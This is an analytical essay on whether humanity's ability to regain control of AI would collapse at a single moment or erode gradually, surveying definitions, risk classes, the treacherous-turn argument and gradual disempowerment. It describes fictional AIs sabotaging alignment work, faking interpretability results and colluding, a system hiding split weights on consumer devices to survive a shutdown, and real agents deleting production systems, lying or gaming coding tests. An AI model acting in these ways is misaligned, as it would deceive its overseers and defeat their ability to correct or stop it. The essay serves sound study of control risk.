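# Losing the Ability to Regain Control of AI: Sudden Threshold or Gradual Erosion

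## What it means to be able to regain control of AI

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective direction. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. It has become more pressing as companies and governments have begun to use AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most discussion concerns how people might lose control. A further question is whether they could regain it, and whether their chance of doing so would disappear suddenly or shrink over years.

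The ability to regain control of AI depends on how likely a government would be to succeed in stopping a dangerous system, and how much harm the attempt would do. Both may change over the coming years. If the system ran in a single data centre and its operators were willing to switch off the machines, the government would almost certainly succeed, and the only harm would be some lost business. Copies of the system in a dozen countries would make success less likely. If hospitals and banks could no longer work without the system, stopping it would do more harm, even if the off switch still worked perfectly.

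### Probability and cost

*Recoverability* has two parts: how likely people would be to regain control of AI systems if they tried, and what that would take in money, time, lost services and lives (the *recovery cost*). Either can change without the other. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of recovery costs. It observes that even a very capable AI system depends on physical things: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and, in some cases, robots. Responders can contain a runaway system by cutting these off, and the paper grades such measures by how much else they would disrupt. The mildest class disrupts no more than a single data centre. The middle class shuts down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and interrupts networks. The most drastic class shuts down power and production across wide areas.

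The last measure, a blackout, shows most clearly that a shutdown can be nearly sure to work and still be something no government would order. Software does not run without electricity, so a wide enough blackout is more likely to stop the system than anything milder. But according to Gruetzemacher, it would also probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, so he would reserve it for cases in which humanity was about to lose its power to decide anything.

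Less damaging measures have the opposite weakness. Closing one cloud region, for example, helps only if the system depends on machines that the authorities can find and reach. Gruetzemacher describes a system that has split its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among many consumers' devices and left behind a small program that reassembles them once news reports suggest that the emergency is ending. If responders lifted the shutdown without removing this hidden copy, they would again face a system outside their control. If they kept the shutdown in place permanently, the damage would keep growing.

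A case from December 2025 shows the pattern at low stakes. A coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, had the routine job of fixing a bug, and it deleted the live production environment and rebuilt it (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026, *Signals in the Noise*). The service was down for 13 hours, though restoring it was possible throughout.

The two measures also affect each other. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders who know an emergency shutdown would do only manageable harm are more likely to authorise one, so food reserves and backup power would improve the odds that somebody acts. Because the definition of recoverability includes the words "if they tried", a society that could switch its systems off but cannot agree to do so has a good chance of regaining control under that definition, even though its actual chance is poor.

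Recoverability can also rise. Gruetzemacher proposes hardware that cannot run autonomous systems without cryptographic authorisation, and human-held physical controls for rapidly shutting down energy plants. These could make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though very expensive. Both proposals are untested, and the cost classes are rough order-of-magnitude judgements.

The two measures can be combined into a single curve. For any sacrifice *c* that people are prepared to make at time *t*, there is some probability *p*(*c*, *t*) that they would regain control. Being willing to sacrifice more never makes the best available plan worse, so the curve rises with *c* until it reaches a ceiling. Recoverability can decline in two ways. The curve can shift to the right, so that the same chance of success requires a larger sacrifice each year, or the ceiling can drop, so that no sacrifice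 gives a good chance. Loss of control is permanent when the ceiling has fallen close to zero.

### Three dates

"The day we lose control" can mean at least three different days. One is the day people visibly lose control, when a system openly ignores its operators or does damage they cannot stop. Another is the day after which serious efforts to keep or regain control would almost certainly fail, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has called the point of no return. The third is the day people realise they have passed that point.

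Suppose that in March an AI system hides copies of itself on so many machines that nobody could ever remove them all. In September it stops following instructions. Its operators try one fix after another and don't accept until the next summer that none will work. The point of no return was in March, six months before anyone saw a problem. In a case like this, the visible crisis is a bad guide to how much time people have.

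The loss can also become visible before the point of no return. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a capable system has copied itself out of its developer's control but has not yet secured spare machines to run on. If someone notices during this phase, a fast enough response would prevent the point of no return.

Slow losses of control are harder to date. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when control was lost, especially in advance. They point out that a society could already be on the path to a serious loss before any damage shows. Bollinger and colleagues found a mechanism for this in 14 interviews with specialists in AI safety, security and intelligence work. As agents prove useful, their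 operators check the output less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over authority they never meant to give, in steps that may each look unimportant. Bollinger and colleagues also concluded that public information alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold the most telling records, such as a model's internal logs. Their findings are expert judgement, and nobody has yet tested them against real cases.

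### Competing definitions

The main official definitions of loss of control differ on permanence, so whether an event counts depends on the definition used. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's definition has no such condition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes both.

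The 2026 edition changed the definition to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older wording left it unclear whether cases counted if recovery was possible but extremely hard. The new wording includes these cases, but it gives no figure for "extremely costly", so two readers can accept the definition and still disagree about whether an event meets it.

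A footnote in the 2026 edition also limits the chapter on loss of control to *active* cases, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. A separate chapter on human autonomy partly covers *passive* cases, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of research goals published six months later, keeps the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and expressly includes passively ceding control.

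The European definition appears in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign under the EU's AI Act. In the text at *AI Act Documents*, loss of control means risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition does not mention regaining that ability. The Code lists difficulty of reversal only among the features that contribute to a risk being "systemic", along with speed and dependence on a model's reach. To be systemic, a risk must come from highly capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the chain of businesses that use the model. A temporary loss of control could meet all three conditions.

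Taken literally, the European wording covers even fairly small incidents. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. In neither case could people "reliably direct" the system. Stix and colleagues think the drafters did not mean to include such events, since neither could have a significant impact on the EU market. That seems the better reading.

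*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and then reliably achieve them. In its example, a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry, so power over things is only part of being in control. On this definition, control comes in degrees. One group can keep control of a situation in which another has lost it, and losing control of a minor matter need not mean losing control of a major one. Disruption by AI far less capable than people can be enough to make them lose some control, even if no AI system gains any. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

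Each of these choices biases the later argument. If loss of control means that no path back exists, it is a yes-or-no condition that becomes true on a particular date, which makes a decisive moment easy to imagine. If control is a matter of degree, gradual loss appears almost everywhere, including in ordinary life before AI, and the definition needs a further criterion to identify the losses that nobody could ever undo. Leaving out the passive cases removes much of the evidence for slow decline before anyone has weighed it. The word "reliably" lets the European definition allow for degrees of control, but the definition concerns a single model. A country might be able to shut down any one model it uses and still be unable to manage if it shut them all down.

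Defining loss of control by a cutoff can make a gradual decline look like a sudden change. Suppose the chance that people could regain control without unacceptable losses fell by one percentage point a month, from 90% to 10%. With a cutoff of 50%, humanity would count as having lost the ability to regain control after 40 months, even though nothing unusual happened that month. The sharp threshold that matters for policy is a short interval in which the chance falls from high to low faster than people can respond. Whether one exists depends on AI systems and institutions, not on the wording of a definition.

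### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to get past the disagreement over wording by examining the loss-of-control scenarios that researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, and the team plotted these by severity and persistence. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set in motion. Persistence does not include repair. In their analogy of falling dominoes, interrupting the harm means stopping the cascade, and standing the fallen pieces up again is a separate job. Persistence is therefore narrower than recovery cost, which counts both.

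From the graph they drew three degrees:

- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience that is easy to contain. The deleted database and the unwanted purchase belong here, and Stix and colleagues do not count them as loss of control.
- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline.
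- **Strict loss of control**: the most severe and permanent outcomes. All four scenarios in this group end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues separate deviation from bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold they took from a 2011 US government assessment of which events count as national emergencies and adjusted for inflation. They offer the other boundary, existential catastrophe, as an illustration and define it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They warn that the boundaries are inexact, that an event can cascade from one degree into the next, and that the middle category probably needs finer divisions.

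Few of the scenarios gave enough detail to measure persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes of their graph, severity and persistence. The graph therefore cannot show how the two differ. If people lived comfortably but could never again overrule the AI systems that run their world, the loss of control would be permanent, but its severity in dollars might be small. Gruetzemacher allows for outcomes of this general kind, in which people survive at the margins but can never regain control. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain to estimate, so the outcome that most concerns writers on gradual loss is not among the 12.

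### Three views of how the chance might go

Barrett and colleagues sort the literature by how quickly control is lost, from fast, open takeovers to losses that take years. The literature contains three main views. In the first, there is a decisive moment, perhaps when a powerful system escapes its developer, and recovery goes from likely to nearly hopeless within a short interval. In the second, people lose control gradually as they come to depend on AI and reversing course becomes harder, and no single step accounts for most of the loss. In the third, a long decline ends suddenly. Weaknesses build up until society reaches what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability, in which a malfunction or a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) would be enough to cause loss of control. Some trigger then causes that loss.

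## The view that control is lost at a single decisive moment

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the idea of a decisive moment the "decisive hypothesis". It holds that the danger lies in "abrupt large-scale events" that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh traces the hypothesis mainly to the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, and thinks it leaves out a slower route to the same end.

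### Ord's decisive moment

Ord wrote in 2020, in a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point where humanity failed. He meant a single event, and he explicitly excluded combinations of events that are bad only when added together. In a Future of Life Institute interview on *The Precipice*, he predicted that schoolchildren would one day learn about the present period as a bigger turning point than the industrial or agricultural revolution.

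The 2020 passage is a definition that doesn't specify how fast things would go wrong. Even a fifty-year decline would have a last date on which people could have turned back, and a historian could call that date the decisive moment. Showing that the chance of recovery would collapse quickly requires a claim about how AI systems would behave, which Bostrom supplied.

### Why good behaviour could end abruptly

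According to a summary on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else and become a "singleton", a single power that shapes the future of all intelligent life from Earth. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a superiority great enough for complete world domination. The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on what others have, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The argument does not strictly need domination, since an attack that destroyed both civilisation and the attacking system would be just as final for people.

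Bostrom's idea of a *treacherous turn* explains why people might see no sign of this in advance. The wiki entry *Treacherous Turn* describes a system whose goals differ from its makers'. While the system is weak, it would lose a fight, and its operators could shut it down or change its goals, so it does better by cooperating, trading and appearing friendly. As its abilities grow, so does its chance of winning. Eventually it can take what it wants by force and resist any attempt to switch it off, so it no longer has a reason to cooperate.

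Smooth growth in an AI system's ability could produce a sudden change in its behaviour. Let *C* be the value of continuing to cooperate, *W* the value of winning a conflict and *L* the value of losing one, all judged by the system's own goals. If the system estimates its chance of winning at *p*, conflict is the better choice when *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*, which means when *p* > (*C* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*). With *C* = 60, *W* = 100 and *L* = 0, the cutoff is 60%, so the operators would see a well-behaved system while *p* rose from 10% to 59%, and it would turn against them at 61%.

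The cutoff depends on the system's circumstances. A system that expects its odds to keep improving would do better to wait until it was almost certain to win, which would make the turn later and harder to defeat. A system that its developer plans to replace next week has little to gain from cooperating. Its *C* is close to its *L*, so the cutoff drops towards zero. It might act despite very poor odds and fail visibly. The argument also depends on the system having stable goals and a good estimate of its own strength. A system that had muddled goals or overrated itself would be detected sooner.

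### One attempt that nobody can repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), separate the time before AI is able to kill everyone from the time after, because people can learn from failed tests only in the first period. In a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post critical of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book wrote that before, "you can observe your failures and learn from them", and after, "failure kills the observer".

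*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It draws on the history of space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to fix a battery problem accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, including the one that would have repaired the antenna. An off switch for an AI system has the same weakness, because it protects people only against errors that leave the switch working.

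Yudkowsky's second example, the Mars Observer probe, shows how a test can mislead. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on the ground could reproduce those eleven months. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between test conditions and real ones is far wider for AI. People can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill them, and such a system, if it reasons correctly, will know that it is too weak. He compares this to deciding whether to trust somebody with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten.

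Some critics answer that AI will improve gradually, so people will have time to adjust. Yudkowsky replies that the German army also crossed the French border in 1940 one battalion at a time. France had expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invasion for at least three days and probably a week, long enough to move troops into place. The Germans got through faster, and France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post restated the point in terms of control theory, saying that control is lost when a system drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. That is very close to the definition of a sharp threshold, and it means the speed of the human response matters as much as the speed of the AI.

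Several researchers accept that there will be a first critical attempt but think Yudkowsky overstates its importance. The same discussion quotes Paul Christiano, who expects people to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments", and Joe Carlsmith, who points out that people still learn from failures that don't end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky's defenders agree that people will learn something but question whether they will learn enough.

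Another participant objected that this makes the dispute about how much of what works on weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, and that nothing in the post establishes how much does. The objection seems right. The probes show that a project with one attempt can fail despite careful testing, but they don't show how often. As one commenter noted, the German plan of 1940 was also a single attempt, and it worked.

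The argument also depends less on a single moment than it first appears to. Yudkowsky applies the idea of having only one try to a whole project, much as a shoemaker can try many shoe designs but usually gets only one try at launching the company. On this argument, failure at superintelligence will be final, whether it happens in a single week or through ten years of small mistakes.

### Kokotajlo's date before the takeover

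People who worked on AI risk often planned their careers around the year in which AI might seize political control of the world. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that they should instead plan around the day they would lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which might come years earlier.

- A developer has a superhuman system safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it with its makers' goals. Other groups will soon build their own versions and release them, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The only thing that could oppose their systems is another unaligned one. Conquest might take years, but people have already lost.
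- No single system is very powerful, but weak AI systems run parts of the economy and capabilities improve much faster than safety methods. The business is so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow it down or to keep AI out of positions of power. Those who worry about the risk wish they had built a political movement earlier.
- AI is good at persuasion and little else. Public argument has become so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the people who worked on the risk may have fallen out with one another or lost their judgement.

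Only the contained superhuman system fits Bostrom's picture, with a capable AI and rivals close behind. In the other two examples, money and factional support build up until nothing can be done, and it would be hard to identify the month when that happened. These examples also concern something narrower than humanity's ability to regain control. If AI is weak at everything except persuasion, governments could still switch it off immediately, though it might be impossible to persuade them to try.

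Kokotajlo partly concedes this in his last paragraph, where he allows that influence might fade over several years and that the fading may have begun long ago. He still speaks of a single day, and he supports this by quoting Ord's point that people should focus on when they can act rather than when the disaster arrives. This is sensible planning advice, since a planner can use an approximate deadline, but it settles very little about how control would be lost.

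### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea concrete with a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they offer the story as a best guess at one of many possible futures. It shows what a decisive moment might look like from inside, but it is not evidence that events would go this way.

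In September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded looking honest more than being honest, and its goals differ from the ones its makers wrote down. It does not try to escape, because if it keeps looking trustworthy, it will get to design its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, which suggests Agent-4 may have been sabotaging that work. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Someone leaks an internal memo to the press, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company.

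The story's two endings diverge in October 2027, when the committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5. By mid-2028, Agent-5 controls all the company's computing power. In mid-2030, its successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the story, the point of no return comes after the vote. In December 2027, two months after the vote, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup but holds back because humans could still probably "pull the plug". Kokotajlo and colleagues call that December probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The open takeover comes two and a half years later, the kind of gap Kokotajlo described in 2020.

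People also make visible decisions after the vote. In November OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy, and when the Chinese leader offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, the American president turns them down. But by then Agent-5 is choosing what the committee sees. It has also built a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which works in every test case but falsely reports that its intentions are harmless. The October vote feels decisive because it is the last big decision that people make with the real evidence in front of them.

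The committee's vote could also have come too late. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers question isolated copies one by one, catch them telling contradictory lies, and then shut Agent-4 down. This works because Agent-4 does not fight back. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by some of the same writers, drops that assumption. If Agent-4 could have resisted successfully in October, control had already been lost before the committee voted.

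Kokotajlo and colleagues also think it "very plausible" that nobody would have noticed the scheming. In that case there would be no memo or vote, and people would pass the point of no return without knowing it.

Even the better ending gives enormous power to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing the team's later work, describe the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

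### Whether early failures would give enough warning

The most natural objection to the decisive view is that weaker systems would misbehave first, clumsily and in public. Sam Marks expects that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it well, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods. The calculation behind the treacherous turn partly supports him, since a system facing replacement has reason to act even when it is unlikely to succeed. In *AI 2027*, too, the misaligned system Agent-4 leaves traces of its misbehavior.

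In *Will there be warning shots?*, a section of an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares think that warnings may come and that some already have. By August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models had cheated on coding problems, and a version of OpenAI's o1 had lied and tried to overwrite its successor's weights. Yudkowsky and Soares say the public shrugged this off, partly because the incidents came from contrived laboratory set-ups and happened only a small fraction of the time.

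They do not expect warning signs to grow in proportion to the danger. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. A disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a bioweapon, AI companies might argue that they needed to build smarter models that were harder to trick.

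*The Lemoine Effect*, another part of the supplement, adds that the most easily alarmed person always raises the alarm too early, and that after others rightly dismiss it, the alarm is hard to raise again when the danger is real. The name refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient.

This answer changes the argument. Bostrom's system is dangerous because it gives no warning signs, whereas in the supplement there are plenty of signs and people get used to them. That failure of attention and institutions develops over time, so it fits the view that control is lost gradually at least as well as the view that it is lost at a single moment.

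Another point in the supplement supports the decisive view more strongly. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable cause, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI model misbehaves, developers instead retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. Doing this after every visible failure may leave developers mainly with failures that nobody can see.

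Another objection is that AI development so far doesn't fit this view. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, in which each rung brings a bigger reward and the top one, which nobody can see, explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* answers that nothing in the record of AI to date suggests such a rung, and that the book dwells on accidents while ignoring the reactors and spacecraft that worked.

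The complaint about selective examples is fair. The record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all study of AI so far has taken place below any fatal threshold, and the record would look much the same whether or not one lay ahead. But experience can show how well safety methods that worked on one generation of models work on the next, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

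### Defenders with AI of their own

A decisive advantage is relative, so it may never arise if everyone's AI improves together. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that China is unlikely to lose its power to the United States if its AI always stays nearly as good. The same document gives the usual answer, that a small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 at its peak makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead is worth more than eight years of progress at the earlier pace. The scenario also acknowledges that such a pace would soon run into limits.

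Much therefore depends on how long AI remains good enough to help with defence and safety research but not yet able to win a conflict. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) expects this period to be short, by analogy with Go, where AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. But Go is a single skill, and MIRI itself expects weaker AI to be superhuman at some things and poor at others, so the analogy is loose. A commenter on *The Problem* thought three years with near-human systems would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely.

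Defenders also need AI that is on their side. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain monitors Agent-5 with Agent-4, which is colluding with it, and with older models that can't keep up. The American and Chinese systems later make a secret bargain at humanity's expense. Yudkowsky expects something similar of any group of unaligned superintelligences, since they could gain more by cooperating than by policing one another for people's benefit. He adds that if a plan for AI systems to police each other failed, nobody would be left to try another. Still, a weaker model, Agent-3, first exposes Agent-4 in September, and six of the ten people on the committee overrule the warning in October.

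Some people who hold this view now want the transition to take longer. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than one year. In the team's new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040 and keeps each step reversible. If governments can lengthen the transition in this way, the sharpness of the threshold depends partly on what they do beforehand.

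## The view that control is lost gradually, with no decisive moment

A slower transition would give people more time to correct mistakes, but they could still lose control through many small steps, each too minor to fight over. Writers who worry about this often predict that people's influence over their economies and governments will shrink over years, with no single step accounting for most of the loss. They often add that the phrase "the point of no return" does not name a real event, because whether people can turn back depends on who is trying and what means they have.

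Control could be lost gradually without lacking a decisive moment, and it could lack a decisive moment without being lost gradually. A bank account that loses the same sum every month declines gradually but still reaches zero on a particular day. Control could also collapse within a week while people still disagreed about when the collapse became unavoidable.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the prediction in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think large institutions serve people, however badly, partly because people vote, strike, boycott and pass laws, but mainly because economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without people. Companies need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend those wages, so companies make things that people want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and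 about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. It is easy to overlook how much depends on this need for people, because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

If AI did most mental work better and more cheaply than people, it would remove the need for them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to more complex work, but AI may compete for the complex work too. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that did not. Employers of human workers also have to follow minimum-wage and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Companies and students may stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the change even before the technology was ready. As less money went to workers, companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

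People might get little warning from wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero. In the model, which was inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. That need is weaker in "rentier states", which live on oil money or similar income instead of taxes. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the military and take less notice of everyone else. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position, and if it policed its citizens with AI, it would not have to worry about officers refusing orders.

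Culture also depended on people because an ideology needed living followers, so one that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the material became part of later models' training data. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, later behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the character had spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

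These systems can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between them can also do damage. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also weaken another. If a government supported everyone who had lost work to AI, they could still buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

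Control could be lost gradually even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, stresses that the systems need not revolt or even collude. This is the main difference from Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it means that aligning AI with its makers' goals would not remove the danger. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping this loss of control.

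### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call the end state *disempowerment*, in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In *relative* disempowerment, the milder of the two forms they describe, people remain well off, or even get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. They live on investments or state payments, GDP grows and crime falls. Politicians still hold office, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have in some ways become more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

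In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, though entertainment might still be almost free. AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers stop making costly goods for customers who have little money.

Chin and colleagues compare this account with work by Bales (2024), which distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. In domination, AI systems actively rule people. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment looks most like disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment most like incapacitation. Neither requires domination, so there might never be an AI ruler for people to overthrow.

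Most of this is argument about the future, and the evidence from current AI use is indirect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations, looks at people whose reliance on AI distorts their picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. Merely deferring to a chatbot does not count. The study suggests how such cases could add up. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams outperform people working alone, but their work expresses systematically different values from the work of people without AI, important work could drift away from human values even while people are still doing it. This is a plausible link between individual habits and the fate of institutions, but it depends on both conditions.

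### Dependence and the rising price of the off switch

Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop answering to people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how people might come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. They expect firms to use AI first for emails and administrative tasks, then for whole departments and supply chains. Business would move too fast for human managers to follow, so firms would need still more AI to keep up. Eventually essential infrastructure and markets could not run without it, and people would have lost the skills to take over again.

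On this view, people would give up control to AI in small decisions that each saved time or money, without anyone seizing it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "irreversible entanglement" and compare it to the power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense harm. Armed forces would be in the same position, since a country that removed AI from its military would be weaker than rivals that kept theirs.

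The off switch would still work, but using it would cause more disruption every year. The argument therefore doesn't support calling the loss of control "irreversible." People can relearn skills, and a hospital that keeps paper records and trained staff could manage for a while without AI. Competition would make the dependence permanent if any country that ended its reliance on AI then fell behind those that had not.

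Hendrycks and colleagues think control could also be lost quickly. They expect that automation could affect entire sectors at once, and they list the erosion of control alongside two faster routes to losing it: an AI agent that somebody lets loose, and automated AI research that advances faster than its safeguards.

### Whether people would notice and stop it

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could prevent a gradual loss of control just because they had time to see it coming. If a government protected human jobs, companies that wanted to replace workers would use money they had earned from automation to lobby against the protection and campaign to change public opinion. The more limits on AI cost, the stronger the motive to evade them would be. If only some countries adopted limits, the most powerful economies might be the ones where people had the least influence.

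Mowshowitz thinks this problem is harder than agreeing to pause AI development. A pause mainly has to bind the developers, whereas limits on use would have to bind every firm, government and person that could gain from handing a task to AI.

People might also fail to notice a gradual loss of control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces, control might decrease too subtly for anyone to detect before commanders had ceded their authority. It adds that researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Without such a definition, two officers could disagree about whether disempowerment had happened under the same command system.

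In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts like these leave out opposition. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as onlookers. New technologies have often provoked organised resistance, from the machine-breaking Luddites onwards, and resistance to AI has already begun. Creative workers have gone on strike over it, campaigners have held hunger strikes, and others have tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese state's grip on its economy to produce different outcomes from the American market, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence unlikely.

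This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt mainly to say that a state with advanced AI could predict and prevent it. Resistance may also fail. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Entanglement could also take a political form. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and companies depend on AI and who would use their votes and money to defend it.

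Differences between countries would preserve some places where people still had influence, as long as those places did not fall too far behind. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much competition would disadvantage places that show restraint, which neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues measure.

Even a gradual loss of control could leave people too little time to respond. Mowshowitz notes that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. Benjamin Todd, summarising the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, said it could take perhaps five to ten years, and Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could arrive sooner. If control were lost over six years and a treaty took eight to negotiate, the treaty would come too late even if the decline were smooth.

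### Why a slow loss might be permanent

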